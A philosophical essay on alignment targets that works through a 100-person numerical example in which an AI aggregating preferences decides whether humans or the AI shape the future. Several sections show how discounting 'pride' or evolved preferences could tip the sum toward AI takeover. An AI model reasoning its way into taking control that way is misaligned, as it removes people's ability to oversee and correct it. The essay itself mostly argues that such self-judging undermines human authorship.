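Developers can also write down what they want the model to respect. In constitutional AI, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2022, people draw up a list of principles. Models then use the principles to criticise and revise their own answers and to choose between pairs of answers. The researchers say they chose the first list "in a fairly ad-hoc way" for research purposes. Conitzer and colleagues therefore ask who has a say in the principles, as they do about ratings. Halpern and colleagues add that somebody must still decide what happens when two principles conflict.

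Anthropic's later constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec, which are longer documents of this kind, generally rank the developer's rules above instructions from businesses that use the model, and those above instructions from individual users. This ranking depends on people's roles, not on how good or well informed their preferences are, and it isn't a method of combining everyone's preferences. Both documents also tell models not to undermine people's ability to oversee and correct them. This rule would appeal to people who want humanity to author its own future, but also to people who only fear that the model has faults.

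*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* rejects combined preferences as the alignment target. It argues that people form preferences for reasons, so preferences are only evidence of what matters to them. For example, most users might say they would enjoy a model that can write copyrighted short stories. Adding up their answers would measure enjoyment, but the same users might consider this use wrong after thinking about the writers. The paper suggests giving those writers a veto.

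The paper also raises practical objections. Different people's gains and losses are hard to compare, and no central planner could gather and process everyone's preferences. Companies and governments able to build such a planner would have little incentive to make it impartial, so the more likely outcome, according to the paper, is a tyranny of their own values.

It proposes that each AI system follow standards that suit its role and that the people it affects have negotiated. A self-driving car should obey the rules of the road, and an assistant should meet an ideal of good assistance. If a user wants to hurt someone out of anger, a good assistant might try to dissuade him and might refuse to help. This is an output filter, because the assistant doesn't weigh the user's anger against the victim's fear. The assistant can also refuse to help with an assault without knowing whether the user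 is cruel, frightened or misinformed, whereas an observer who wants to exclude sadism has to work out why someone wants something.

Negotiation has the same weakness as Goodin's mutual forbearance, because a small minority has little to bargain with. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* responds that fair standards may have to be ones nobody could reasonably reject, and it allows hypothetical agreements where people haven't made real ones. But someone then has to decide which objections are reasonable, and the settled bigot will say his own objection is reasonable.

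The paper says there are many reasons to leave moral and political reasoning to people, since otherwise we might cede "our moral and political autonomy entirely to machines". But it doesn't treat human authorship as one more preference to add up. It accepts that AI systems already automate some moral and political judgements, and looks for ways to help these systems reason better.

Rodemann and colleagues also doubt that developers should align AI with observed human behaviour, which they call empirical alignment. They contrast this with prescriptive alignment, whose target is a set of axioms chosen in advance. They think people are reasonably good at stating rational principles but rather bad at acting on them. For example, a rater may agree that the order of two answers shouldn't affect which one is better, yet tend to pick the first. A developer who adopts the principle can correct that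 choice without a theory of what each rater really wants. But principles of consistency don't filter out malice, because a bigot can be consistent. Excluding his preference would take an axiom about cruelty or equal respect, and whoever chose it would be doing what Harsanyi did when he drew up his list.

Rodemann and colleagues also describe putting humans at the centre as a bias. They worry that an AI trained to value what people find useful will miss parts of nature that people don't care about or can't perceive. This claim is about what an AI can discover, so someone could accept it and still want humans to decide what to do with the discoveries. Rodemann and colleagues still want developers to keep studying systems after release and to correct them then, when it is easier to see what each correction does.

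Leaving aside proposals that aim directly at preserving human power, the targets compare as follows.

| Target | What it filters | Ground | Stage | Who filters | Human authorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Errors, bad plans and wishes people would disown; malice only if it fades | What people would want if they knew more and grew | Before and while combining wishes | The AI, under rules its programmers choose; a Last Judge might stop it | Yudkowsky names it as an aim but adds no rule to protect it |
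| Russell's machines | Sadism, with envy and pride as separate questions | Harsanyi's argument about goodwill | When combining preferences | The designers | The three principles don't mention it |
| Training on human judgements | The views of people nobody asked, tastes outside the question and, with majority verdicts, minority judgements | Convenience, and standards such as harmlessness | Recruitment, instructions and scoring | Developers and raters | Counts only if it affects raters' judgements |
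| Developers' written principles | Answers that break the principles | The developer's standards | During training and use | The developer | Anthropic and OpenAI protect human oversight of AI |
| Negotiated standards | Actions that break agreed norms | Agreement that nobody could reasonably reject | When the system acts | The people affected, or whoever works out what they would agree to | *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* gives human autonomy as a reason to limit what machines decide |
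| Prescriptive alignment | Choices that break the axioms | People state principles better than they follow them | Before developers look at behaviour | Whoever chooses the axioms | The definition doesn't mention it |

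## What would each filter do to the wish for human authorship?

If an AI combined everyone's preferences, some of these filters would leave the wish for human authorship alone and others would remove most of it. The AI's decision would also depend on how strongly people hold the wish and how much better a future the AI could make.

### A hundred people and two futures

In this invented example, an AI must choose for a society of 100 people between a future that they make and one that it makes for them. If we count only things like health, wealth and company, each person would get 60 units from the human-made future and 70 from the AI-made one. Eighty of them also want people to make the future, which is worth another 20 units to each of them. The other twenty don't care who makes it. If the AI filters nothing, the totals are

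100 × 60 + 80 × 20 = 7,600 for the human-made future

100 × 70 = 7,000 for the AI-made future

and people stay in charge.

All eighty have the same mixture of motives. Of each one's 20 units, 4 rest on false forecasts that the AI would govern badly, 6 come from pride in humanity, and 10 come from valuing human decision and achievement for their own sake.

| What the AI removes | What remains of each person's 20 units | Human-made future | AI-made future |
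|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 7,600 | 7,000 |
| False forecasts | 16 | 7,280 | 7,000 |
| Pride | 14 | 7,120 | 7,000 |
| False forecasts and pride | 10 | 6,800 | 7,000 |
| The whole wish | 0 | 6,000 | 7,000 |

Removing either the forecasts or the pride leaves people in charge, but removing both puts the AI in charge. Each of the eighty people's wishes counts for 20 units, and each must keep 12.5 to make up the AI's lead of 1,000. The AI therefore ends up in charge if it removes more than 7.5 units from each person, or if it discounts the whole wish uniformly by more than 37.5 per cent.

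### Mistakes and ill will

Correcting the forecasts is the filter the AI can best justify, since the eighty wanted a good future and were wrong about which one would be better. But it would have to correct everyone's mistakes. Some of the twenty may not realise how much they would miss having anything important to decide. If all twenty came to value human decision and achievement at 10 units each on realising this, they would add 200 to the 6,800 and the two futures would tie. The figure of 70 is also a forecast. If the AI overrated its own future by 3 units per person, the correct total would be 6,700, and the human-made future would win even after the AI had removed both the false forecasts and the pride.

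Harsanyi's exclusion of antisocial preferences would remove little or nothing. The eighty accept that the other twenty will be somewhat less healthy and rich, but they don't want this to happen. A few may envy the machine for governing better than people do, and envy is on Harsanyi's list. But Harsanyi meant the list to stop one person's ill will from hurting another, and if the machine has no interests, keeping it out of power doesn't hurt it.

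The wish would be harder to classify if AI systems did have interests. Chang cites the legal scholar Paul Brest, who thought it unfair when people, even unconsciously, don't give a minority the sympathy they routinely give their own group. People can do this without hostility. If some AI systems could be better or worse off, many people's pride in humanity might include such indifference, and Chang's principle of equal concern would then exclude it. A demand that no machine should ever have a say would start to look like the law school's rule against black applicants. Harsanyi's list would still allow the pride, because it excludes only hostile preferences.

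Even then, the AI might not need to filter anyone's pride, because it could add the interests of AI systems to the sum. If those systems together stood to lose more than 600 units under the human-made future, the AI-made future would have the higher total even if the wish for human authorship were counted in full. Adding these interests would also be easier to defend than deciding how much of a person's attachment to humanity is indifference to machines.

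### One's own say and everyone else's

Dworkin's filter excludes preferences about what other people get, so the AI would have to work out whom the wish concerns. In *What Is Equality?* (1981), Ronald Dworkin divided preferences into three kinds. Personal preferences are about one's own experiences or situation. Political preferences are about how the community should distribute its goods, resources and opportunities to others, roughly what he had earlier called external preferences. Impersonal preferences are about things other than anybody's life or situation, such as wanting science to advance even though neither you nor anyone you know will make the discoveries. He allowed that the kinds may overlap and that some preferences may fit none of them.

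One person's wish for human authorship can include personal, external and impersonal preferences. Lena wants a vote on whether to build a dam in her valley. This preference is personal, because Dworkin counts political power as part of a person's own circumstances. He says that someone with no role in deciding whether to protect an environment he cherishes from pollution is poorer than someone with an important role. Lena also wants her neighbours, who would gladly leave such questions to an AI, to decide them with her. This preference is external, because it concerns who else decides. Her hope that people will still be making discoveries and writing books in a thousand years is impersonal.

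If the AI excludes external preferences, it has to ignore what Lena wants for her neighbours. In the example, this changes the verdict if more than 7.5 of each person's 20 units concern who else decides. But her own say is hard to separate from theirs, because her vote on the dam helps decide whether her neighbours' fields will flood. If the AI counted only her wish to decide matters that affect nobody else, it would exclude her wish to vote on the dam and any wish to help decide humanity's future.

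Chang would let Lena refuse an AI's guidance in her own life, whatever moral or religious view lay behind her refusal. He quotes the economist Michael Hanemann, who pointed out that economists estimating the demand for fish had never excluded Catholics for eating it out of duty. Chang's approach protects much of what people mean by running their own lives, but not Lena's wish that humanity as a whole should do the same, unless everyone prefers that outcome.

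Chang also mentions a narrower filter from the legal scholar C. Edwin Baker, who thought it was sometimes legitimate to count external preferences, but not when they deny the inherent equality or worth of persons. Lena's preference would pass. She wants her neighbours to share in the decision because she thinks they are as capable of it as she is. The filter would exclude a wish that only people of her own nation should make the future.

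Dworkin's treatment of impersonal preferences is more favourable to the wish than it first appears. He imagines a man, Charles, who hopes no species will ever become extinct. The community builds a useful dam that wipes out a small fish, and Charles cares so little about anything else that only a vast sum of public money could make up for his disappointment. Dworkin denies that equality requires the community to pay him, but says Charles must have an equal vote and an equal chance to express his opinion. He also thinks it at least arguable that officials should include the disappointment, perhaps weighted for its intensity, when they compare the dam's costs and benefits. So Dworkin's reasons for ignoring such preferences when a community divides up resources don't justify ignoring them when an AI chooses between two futures, since the eighty aren't asking for compensation if they lose.

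### Goodin's grounds

An AI that justified a filter only by people's own preferences would find some support both for discounting the wish and for giving it more weight. The argument about misleading choices in *Laundering preferences* might apply to a woman who wants people in charge only because she has never pictured anything else, but it applies equally to a man who would hand everything over to an AI so that nobody could blame him for the results.

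Mutual forbearance would suggest that the two groups stop trying to settle each other's future. If the eighty governed themselves and the AI looked after the twenty, the total could reach

80 × 80 + 20 × 70 = 7,800

which is more than either future gives when everyone has to share it. This assumes that the AI would keep to its own part of society and that the eighty would be fully satisfied with governing only themselves. If they want humanity as a whole to make its future, the separation would take away some of their 20 units. Once it took more than 2.5 units from each of them, the total would fall below the 7,600 of the human-made future for everyone. A loss of more than 10 units each would put it below the AI-made future too.

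People's wishes about their own preferences could also count for or against the wish for human authorship. A man may be embarrassed by his pride in humanity, as others are by their patriotism, and an official who ignored that pride would be doing what the man wants. Another man might let a machine decide everything out of laziness, but wish he cared more about deciding things himself. By Goodin's rule, the official should count the preference this man wishes he had.

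The AI might also claim that people's other preferences imply that they want its future, since almost any plan requires health and money. This resembles the argument about the driver who won't wear a seat belt. But the eighty don't deny that they want health and money. They are giving up 10 units of such things for something they value at more than 10, and even the part that would survive correction is worth 10 to them, so their preferences are consistent. If a woman has always insisted on choosing her own work and bringing up her own children, those commitments may imply a wish to decide for herself at least as strongly as they imply a wish to be richer.

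Goodin's last ground concerns the reason for adding up preferences. If the AI adds them up out of sympathy, it has no reason to exclude the wish for human authorship, which isn't malicious. If it adds them up out of respect for people's freedom, it might hesitate to honour a preference for giving up control permanently, as Mill did with people who wanted to sell themselves into slavery. That hesitation doesn't rule out the twenty's interests, because they want the better results and don't want to surrender anything. But it makes Goodin's last ground an awkward basis for discounting the wish of people who want to go on choosing.

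### Discounting for a biased origin

An AI might discount the wish because people evolved to favour their own group. If it cut the wish's weight by 40 per cent, the wish would add only 960 units, and the AI-made future would win by 7,000 to 6,960. However, people's liking for health, comfort and company presumably has an evolved cause too. If the AI discounted everything with such a cause by 40 per cent, the totals would be 4,560 for the human-made future and 4,200 for the AI-made one, and people would stay in charge. The discount changes the result only if the AI applies it to the wish and not to the other preferences, and it would need some reason besides their origin to treat them differently.

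A preference's origin could even count in its favour. In *The Problem of Unauthorized Welfare*, Peter Vallentyne (1991) considers someone who cares excessively about being richer than others. A theory might leave this concern alone if it came from biology or early childhood, because the person couldn't help it, but correct it if the person had deliberately developed it. On such a theory, evolved pride in humanity would count in full, while the same pride would be partly discounted in a philosopher who had talked herself into it. Vallentyne mentions the idea only to show what a filter could take into account, but it is no stranger than discounting evolved preferences and leaving deliberately developed ones alone.

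He also warns that the suspect and respectable parts of a person's preferences may not separate neatly, and that there may be no fact about what someone would want without the suspect part. Pride and valuing human achievement seem likely to be mixed in this way. A woman who is glad that people worked out the age of the universe may both admire the discovery and be proud that her own species made it, without being able to say how much of her gladness comes from each. If the AI attributes 3 of her 20 units to pride instead of 6, and does the same for the rest of the eighty, each person has 13 units left after pride and false forecasts are removed. The human-made future then wins by 7,040 to 7,000.

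### How much better the AI's future is

The verdict depends as much on the AI's advantage as on the filters. If the AI-made future is better by a units a head, and s units of each person's wish remain after filtering, the human-made future wins when

80s > 100a, or s > 1.25a

With all 20 units, people stay in charge if the advantage is below 16. If the AI removes forecasts and pride, 10 units remain, and people stay in charge if the advantage is below 8. So these two corrections change the outcome only when the advantage is between 8 and 16. People would keep control even after both corrections if the AI could make everyone's life better by 5 units, and they would lose it even without the corrections if the AI could make everyone's life better by 20.

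Excluding the wish altogether is much more drastic than discounting it by half, because the AI would then take over for any advantage, even slightly better sleep for everyone. Under a discount of one half, people would still keep control whenever the advantage was below 8.

With persecution, any fixed discount fails once there are enough persecutors. The wish for self-government is different, because those who hold it lose the AI's benefits along with everybody else. Each additional holder brings a gain of 20 units and a loss of 10, so multiplying the population by a million doesn't change the result if the same proportion hold the wish. At full strength, the wish outweighs the loss if more than half of the people hold it. At three-quarters strength, more than two-thirds must hold it.

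The two cases become more alike if the loss falls heavily on a few people. Suppose that 99 people hold the wish and the hundredth has a fatal disease that only the AI would cure, so that he gets nothing from the human-made future. The totals are

99 × 80 = 7,920 for the human-made future

100 × 70 = 7,000 for the AI-made future

and he dies so that the others can govern themselves. Harsanyi's filter can't protect him, because nobody wishes him ill. A discount of a quarter wouldn't save him either, since it leaves 99 × 75 = 7,425. As with people who would gain from driving out their neighbours without hating them, he needs something like a right, in this case a right to treatment whoever governs.

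### Neither full weight nor none

Vallentyne proposes a rule for suspect preferences that doesn't require choosing a percentage. He thinks it wrong to ignore these preferences completely, because people care about them, and wrong to let anyone lose out because of somebody else's suspect preferences. Under his rule, utilitarians first find the option with the highest total when suspect preferences are left out. They then reject every option that leaves anyone worse off than that one, judged by everything the person cares about. Finally, they choose the remaining option with the highest total when all preferences count.

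If the AI treats the whole wish as suspect, the AI-made future has the highest filtered total, at 7,000 against 6,000. The AI has to reject the human-made future because the twenty would each get 60 from it instead of 70. If all 100 held the wish, each would get 80 from the human-made future and 70 from the AI-made one, so the AI would have to leave people in charge even though it regarded their reason as suspect. Chang's rule, under which a filter stops applying if everyone prefers another outcome, gives the same answers.

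Under both rules, the AI would take over even if 99 people held the wish and only one didn't. The majority could avoid this by compensating those who lose. In the original example, if each of the eighty gave up 2.5 units, they could raise the twenty from 60 to 70 and still have 77.5. No one would then be worse off than in the AI-made future, and the full total would still be 7,600, so Vallentyne's rule would favour human control with compensation. This is a reasonable sacrifice for the eighty to make. However, some of what the AI offers, such as extra years of life, may be impossible for one person to give to another.

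Vallentyne called his conditions first approximations and doubted that they were exactly right. What they imply for the wish for human authorship depends largely on whether the AI should treat all of that wish as suspect. If the AI treated only the false forecasts as suspect, the human-made future would have the highest filtered total, at 7,280. The rule would then forbid the AI to take over because the eighty would be worse off.

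### The case for discounting the wish

Some of the people who lose out under human control never asked for it. The eighty are entitled to give up 10 units each of their own health and wealth, but the twenty also lose 10 each because the eighty have views about who should run the world. Children too young to have a view would lose too.

Many of the eighty would say that humans ought to govern themselves, which is a moral claim. Chang cites the political philosopher Brian Barry, who thought it eccentric for a utilitarian to base his judgement about social welfare partly on someone else's. Chang adds that such a utilitarian becomes partly a political pollster, asking what people believe when he should be asking what is true. The popularity of the eighty's view is a poor reason to leave the twenty less healthy if that view is wrong, and if it is right, the AI should leave people in charge even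 if only ten people hold it.

The wish may also be too strong. In an example of Vallentyne's, Maria cares so much about music that hearing Bach instead of Mozart is worth 100 units to her when it should be worth 10. Robert likes Bach least, and Vallentyne thinks he shouldn't have to listen to it just because Maria's feelings are so extreme. Similarly, if only ten people in the society wanted human authorship but each gained 100 units from it, they would make the human-made future worth as much as the AI's. Limiting how much any one person's wish can add would prevent this without calling anybody biased, but someone would have to decide how much it is reasonable to care.

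### The case against discounting it

Part of the wish concerns how people want to live, though the argument from popularity treats it as a political opinion. Harsanyi imagines a choice between two societies. One regulates every minute of its members' lives by the highest moral standards, and may well achieve more economically and culturally. The other leaves people a reasonable amount of free choice. He thinks many of us might prefer the freer society, at least if the gap in achievement weren't unduly large, and he doesn't call this preference a mistake. It is the basis for the procedural utility he assigned to free choice. Anyone who accepts that utility has to explain why a similar preference should lose weight when an AI does the regulating.

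Harsanyi measures how much people want something partly by what they will risk for it, which also supports giving the wish considerable strength. He says that if a man has risked his life to escape a despotic government that barred him from university, we should give high priority to helping him get an education. People have also risked their lives so that their country could govern itself, often with no assurance that they would be richer. This is imperfect evidence about rule by an AI, because the foreign rulers they resisted had often treated them badly, but it suggests that they wanted more than good administration.

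No one has shown that valuing human decision and achievement for their own sake is a bias, either. To call it a bias, the AI would have to assume that only the quality of the result matters, which the eighty deny. They can accept that their forecasts should be corrected, and some will be glad to lose their pride. Neither commits them to thinking that a future is better merely because its people are healthier and richer.

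Yet this defence doesn't give the eighty the verdict they want. In the example, the AI counts their 10 respectable units in full, and they still lose by 200. They can dispute the size of the AI's advantage or of their own pride, or compensate the twenty. But if they believe that people should make the future no matter how much better an AI could make it, no weight in the sum can express that belief. They would have to argue for an output filter, such as a right of self-government.

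## Where does the filtering stop?

The AI cut the wish for human authorship by 40 per cent because people evolved to favour their own group. On that reasoning, it had no reason to spare their liking for health and company, which also evolved. People nearly everywhere also think that they have reason to stay alive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, that they should repay good treatment and that altruism deserves praise. Street (2006) argues in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* that natural selection would have favoured all of these judgements. A creature that saw danger as a reason to do something, or kinship as a reason for harm, would have been less likely to survive or raise young.

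Street thinks people inherit tendencies more basic than the judgements themselves, and that upbringing and reflection then shape those tendencies. One example, which chimpanzees seem to share, is the feeling that help should be returned. She admits the details are speculative. But if humans had evolved like lions, whose males often kill cubs they haven't fathered, we would probably have a different morality even after careful thought.

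Her examples cover the fear of death, parental love, fairness and benevolence. Benevolence matters most here, because Harsanyi excluded malice on the ground that utilitarians act from goodwill. If an evolved cause discredits pride in humanity, it also discredits the goodwill behind the filter. The wish to filter may have a self-flattering cause too, since a designer may enjoy thinking he has risen above the prejudices of his species.

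### Stopping at benevolence

Some philosophers have tried to discredit partiality by its evolutionary origin while keeping impartial concern for everyone. Joshua Greene asked whether we can justify ignoring starving children far away merely because our ancestors could never have met such people and so we evolved to be insensitive to them. Kahane replies that an egoist can ask why he should sacrifice anything for anybody, since his sensitivity to other people's suffering is equally an accident of evolution. If evolutionary accidents matter, we could respond by caring about everyone or about no one.

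Peter Singer, a utilitarian, thinks evolution doesn't discredit impartial benevolence, because natural selection would not have favoured it. Kahane compares this with telling a man who counts the blades of grass in his backyard that his backyard is nothing special, so he should count all the grass in the world. If counting grass is pointless, counting more of it is no improvement. Similarly, if evolution discredits concern for one's own family, extending that concern to strangers doesn't justify it. An AI that replaced people's favouritism towards humans with equal concern for all minds would be taking the same step.

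The AI might try to stop filtering at suffering, which seems bad however evolution has shaped our opinions. Street considers a patient who takes a drug that makes him enjoy the sensation he used to find painful. He may still have good reasons to let his broken leg heal, but the sensation no longer seems to be one of them. She concludes that pain is bad at least partly because the person who has it minds it. If so, the AI can't treat the wish to avoid pain as a response to an independent fact while treating the wish for human authorship as a mere attitude. People usually care far more about pain, but the AI already accounts for that when it adds up preferences by strength.

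### Street's dilemma and the replies

If every value is suspect, nobody has a reason to add up preferences. Street finds that conclusion so implausible that she uses it against realism about value, the view that some things are good or bad no matter what anyone thinks of them, even after reflection. She asks realists how evolution relates to these truths.

Some realists say that evolution's influence on our values has no relation to what is truly good. Street argues that our values could then match the truth only by luck, and that reflection can't correct them because people can test their values only against other values that evolution also shaped. Other realists say that our ancestors survived because they could recognise what was truly good. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and thinks a simpler one does better. Animals that value their young will feed them, much as a reflex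 pulls a hand away from a hot surface. That explains why the tendency spread without assuming that the value is real.

Realists have replied in several ways. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that realists can accept one side of the dilemma if a particular claim about value is true and the other side if it is false, so the dilemma adds nothing to their existing worries about how anyone can know what is valuable. According to *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a common response is that Street's argument would also defeat realism about reasons for belief, which seems crazy because it would make what we have reason to believe depend on our attitudes. Hanson, in *The Real Problem with Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, thinks debunkers confuse a claim that is probably true but harmless with one that is damaging but false. Koon (2021),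 in *The epistemology of evolutionary debunking*, grants that critics have seriously challenged the principles Street relied on, and tries to rebuild the argument without them.

The dispute is unsettled, but neither side gives the AI much reason to discount the wish for human authorship. If the realists' replies work, an evolved origin doesn't by itself discredit a value, and this wish is no more suspect than other evolved values. Street, an anti-realist, concludes that what is valuable depends on what people value, however they came to value it. People can still make mistakes on this view. A man who thinks he should treat people worse because they belong to another group is wrong if he would give up that judgement after testing it against his others, whatever caused it.

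Evolution might discredit some values and not others. Kahane points out that values differ so much between and within cultures that evolution is unlikely to explain them all directly. We might then trust a value less the more evolution shaped it. But he expects thorough filtering to remove a great deal, perhaps including our ordinary attitudes to pleasure, health and death. This would be a problem for the AI, because natural selection had far more opportunity to act on the fear of death than on opinions about who should govern the species. Filtering this way might therefore reduce the weight given to people's wish for the longer, healthier lives the AI offers by more than it reduced the weight given to their wish to refuse them.

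### Five rules and five wishes

To stop somewhere, a filter needs a test other than whether a preference has an evolved or self-flattering cause. Under some familiar tests, officials could remove a preference if satisfying it would harm others, if it depends on a factual error, if its holder would reject it on reflection, or if it is inconsistent with equal concern for everyone. They could also imagine that everyone held the preference and remove it if the result was unacceptable.

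The table applies these rules to five wishes. A sadist wants to watch someone suffer and knows exactly what it is like for the victim. The settled bigot wants the minority out of his town. A mother wants her son to get the only scholarship, whatever his marks. A colonised people want to govern themselves, although their foreign rulers treat them well. The eighty people in the earlier example want humans to shape the future.

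| Wish | Harm to others | Factual error | Rejection on reflection | Equal concern | Everyone holds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadist's | Removed | Kept | Kept if he is unashamed | Removed | Depends on his other values |
| Bigot's | Removed | Kept | Kept | Removed | Depends on how he words it |
| Mother's | Removed | Kept | Kept | Removed when the town awards the scholarship | Removed if she believes in merit |
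| Independence | Removed if anyone loses by it | Kept | Kept | Kept if other residents are treated as equals | Kept if they would grant it to others |
| Human authorship | Removed if the AI's future is the comparison | Kept, less false forecasts | Kept, less any pride people disown | Kept, unless it slights AI systems with interests | Kept |

The harm rule filters out the preferences of the sadist and the bigot, but it also removes far too many others, such as a job applicant's hope of being hired instead of somebody else. The rule also needs a baseline for measuring harm. If the twenty who don't care about human authorship have 60 units each today, the human-made future takes nothing from them. Compared with the 70 they would have under the AI, they lose 10 each. Whether the eighty are harming anyone therefore depends on whether the twenty have a claim to what the AI could give them, which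 the rule doesn't settle.

The easiest filter to defend removes only what rests on factual error. It would remove the parts of the wish for human authorship that depend on false forecasts and leave the rest. But it would also give full weight to a well-informed sadist's preferences, so anyone who began filtering to exclude those would need a further test.

Discarding only the preferences that people would themselves reject on reflection avoids relying on outsiders' judgement, but it favours people who are at ease with themselves. A woman who feels guilty about wanting to leave a cruel husband may lose a preference she ought to act on, while a bigot who feels no guilt keeps his prejudice. Street's account of reflection explains why more thought may not help, since a man who tests his contempt only against other contemptuous opinions will find no reason to reject it.

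Equal concern comes closest to the verdicts most people would give. It removes the sadist's and the bigot's wishes, keeps the colonised people's, and stops the mother from deciding the scholarship. But someone can care about everyone equally and still want to control them. This may be true of a zealot who wants to impose his religion on everyone because he sincerely believes that only it can save them. It may also be true of someone who wants an AI to make every important decision instead of humans. Chang avoids this problem by also excluding preferences about how other people live, but that would remove much of the wish for human authorship too.

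### Imagining that everyone wants it

Gravel, Laslier and Trannoy (2000), in *Consistency between tastes and values*, turned the remaining rule into a formal test. They separate a person's self-interested tastes from their values about how society should combine people's tastes and which results are acceptable. The test supposes that everyone has the person's taste, combines these tastes by the method the person favours, and checks whether the person finds the result acceptable. Suppose Bob, a politician, campaigns against illegal immigration but employs an illegal immigrant as a baby-sitter. If everyone had his taste in baby-sitters and society gave people what they wanted, the result would be the open border he opposes.

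The test can find faults that are less obvious than hypocrisy. Suppose that a man dislikes inequality, wants society to maximise total satisfaction, and gets more pleasure from each extra pound the richer he is, so that an income of x gives him x² units. If two people both have his taste, an equal split of 10 pounds gives

5² + 5² = 50

while a split of 9 and 1 gives

9² + 1² = 82

and his own method recommends the inequality he dislikes. The mother faces a similar conflict if she believes that scholarships should go to merit, since adding up every family's wish for its own child favours the one with the most relatives.

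Gravel and colleagues admit that the test doesn't determine what people should change. Bob could dismiss the baby-sitter or drop his campaign. They also assume in their examples that people care only about their own share, which leaves out malice. The test becomes unreliable when we extend it to the bigot, because the result depends on how we describe his wish. If he wants everyone to drive out people unlike themselves, he has to imagine being expelled himself and may recoil, but if he wants everyone to drive out this particular minority, he has to imagine its members agreeing to go and will be delighted.

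The wish for human authorship passes easily because the test assumes that everyone holds it, so nobody minds what they give up for it. This leaves out the twenty who don't share the wish. The demand for independence has to meet a stricter condition, that those who make it would allow independence to others, including minorities inside their own borders.

### A people's wish to govern itself

Most people regard the wish for national independence as legitimate, and it resembles humanity's wish to author its own future. The United Nations Charter recognises the self-determination of peoples, and the UN applied the principle to colonies in 1960. Yet pride and loyalty to one's own group could explain the demand for independence at least as well as they explain the wish for human authorship.

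In *National Self-Determination* (1990), the philosophers Avishai Margalit and Joseph Raz make group loyalty part of the case for independence. They describe "encompassing groups", whose culture shapes much of a person's life and whose members don't have to achieve anything to belong. People's self-respect depends partly on how others regard their groups. Margalit and Raz say this may be just a brute fact about human beings, but it still gives people an interest in their group's dignity. Self-government is valuable when it serves that interest, and the case for it weakens or disappears if the group lives by persecuting others.

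Margalit and Raz treat a group's forecasts differently from its feelings. Outside observers may be better than the group itself at judging whether persecution is likely. But on matters of respect and dignity, they hold that people's reactions, justified or not, determine up to a point how well off they are. Applied to the eighty, this would mean correcting their false forecasts but counting their pride in full, and people would stay in charge.

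Margalit and Raz value self-government only for what it does for people, so they would have less reason to object if a foreign ruler protected a people's culture and dignity. Stilz (2015), in *Decolonization and Self-Determination*, thinks that even benevolent colonial rule is wrong. She imagines that France annexed Libya after the 2011 uprising, governed it justly and gave Libyans the same vote as French citizens. She thinks Libyans would still have a claim to their own state if they wanted one. A referendum of both populations wouldn't remove that claim, because the French could outvote them. Historical cases match this example less exactly, but Ireland elected members to the British parliament for more than a century, and France gave Algerians full citizenship in the 1950s. Many people still thought that the Irish and the Algerians were entitled to leave.

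Stilz concludes that people have interests both as "takers", who benefit from good institutions, and as "makers", who create institutions together. She compares a state to her university department. She often disagrees with her colleagues about whom to hire, but if the dean overruled their decision she would feel disrespected, even if he appointed the candidate she had wanted. Not everyone feels this way about a state, and Albert Einstein reportedly compared his to a life insurance company. But Stilz thinks that people who value a shared political project are not making a mistake.

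Stilz's argument doesn't refute someone who accepts benevolent colonialism, and she acknowledges that a committed defender of good government might accept it. Such a person can consistently discount both national independence and human authorship. But anyone who supports the colonised people can't reject the wish for human authorship merely because pride helps to explain it. Stilz also limits what makers can demand. States must protect basic rights, and she thinks that if a group's rulers treat it justly and let it vote, its claim can justify imposing moderate burdens on others but may not justify heavy ones. Perhaps the eighty could ask the twenty to accept slightly worse health but couldn't ask the man with the fatal disease to die.

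### When the ruler is a competent AI

Colonial governments also promised prosperity and enlightened administration, as the United States did in the Philippines, and many governed brutally. That is a reason to doubt an AI's promises. But if the AI really would govern well, some objections to colonial rule would be weaker against it. Colonisers set themselves apart as a superior class, and several philosophers argue that denying people a vote is wrong because it marks them as inferior. An AI that governed everybody alike wouldn't rank one people below another, though the objection would return if a company or a government controlled the AI. Colonisers also had to rely on repression because their subjects resisted them, whereas a capable AI might need much less force.

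Humanity is also a poor example of an encompassing group. It has no common culture, and people seldom identify one another as human, since everyone they meet is. The wish to protect humanity's dignity may therefore matter less to most people's self-respect than the wish to protect their nation's. But an AI that governed humanity would also replace the government of every nation, and each people could make its own claim against it. Independence from the AI would also be harder to arrange than a colony's independence. When a colony leaves, both peoples can govern themselves, but if humanity chooses a different future from the AI's, those who prefer the AI's may have nowhere to go.

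The interest in being a maker remains, and the comparison with colonial rule supports the wish for human authorship. Under foreign rule, some people still make the institutions, even if they are the wrong people. If an AI makes every important decision, people everywhere become takers. The AI wouldn't solve this by predicting what they would have chosen and then doing it, because it would be like the dean who appoints the right candidate.

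People might come to accept such a government. American plantation owners overthrew the Hawaiian monarchy in 1893 and the United States annexed the islands five years later, but when Hawaiians eventually voted on statehood, 93 per cent were in favour. Stilz thinks their consent removed the case for restoring independence, but she thinks consent has this effect only where people are free to dissent and nobody has manipulated them into agreeing. Those conditions are difficult to check when the ruler is an AI that may also write the news and teach children. Stilz suggests well-supervised votes to find out what a people wants, and an AI using such votes to find out whether humanity accepted its rule would have to let somebody else supervise them.

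## Who may discount a wish to decide for oneself?

An AI that decided how much the wish for human authorship should count would be judging its own case, as would an AI that supervised the vote on its own rule. Deciding how much a wish counts usually doesn't go against the wish itself. If a scholarship committee discounts a mother's wish that her son win, he can still win. But people who wish for human authorship want humans to settle the important questions about their future, and few questions matter more than whether humans or an AI should settle the rest. A dean who takes a hiring decision away from a department goes against its wish to decide, even if the dean appoints the candidate it wanted. Similarly, an AI that answers the question of who should decide has already acted against the wish for human authorship, even if it counts that wish in full and leaves people in charge.

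*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them, so being in control includes deciding what one wants. The paper distinguishes whoever sets the goals from the system that carries them out. An AI that only carried out people's combined wishes would be such a system. If it also chose which wishes counted, it would be setting goals too, and people would lose some control however well it served the remaining goals.

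This loss can change the verdict. In the earlier example, eighty of a hundred people each get 20 units from human authorship, and the human-made future wins by 7,600 to 7,000. Suppose that 10 of those 20 units depend on people settling this very question themselves. If the AI settles it, those 10 units are gone whatever it decides, and the human-made future comes to

100 × 60 + 80 × 10 = 6,800

The AI would then have a reason to take over that didn't exist until it took up the question.

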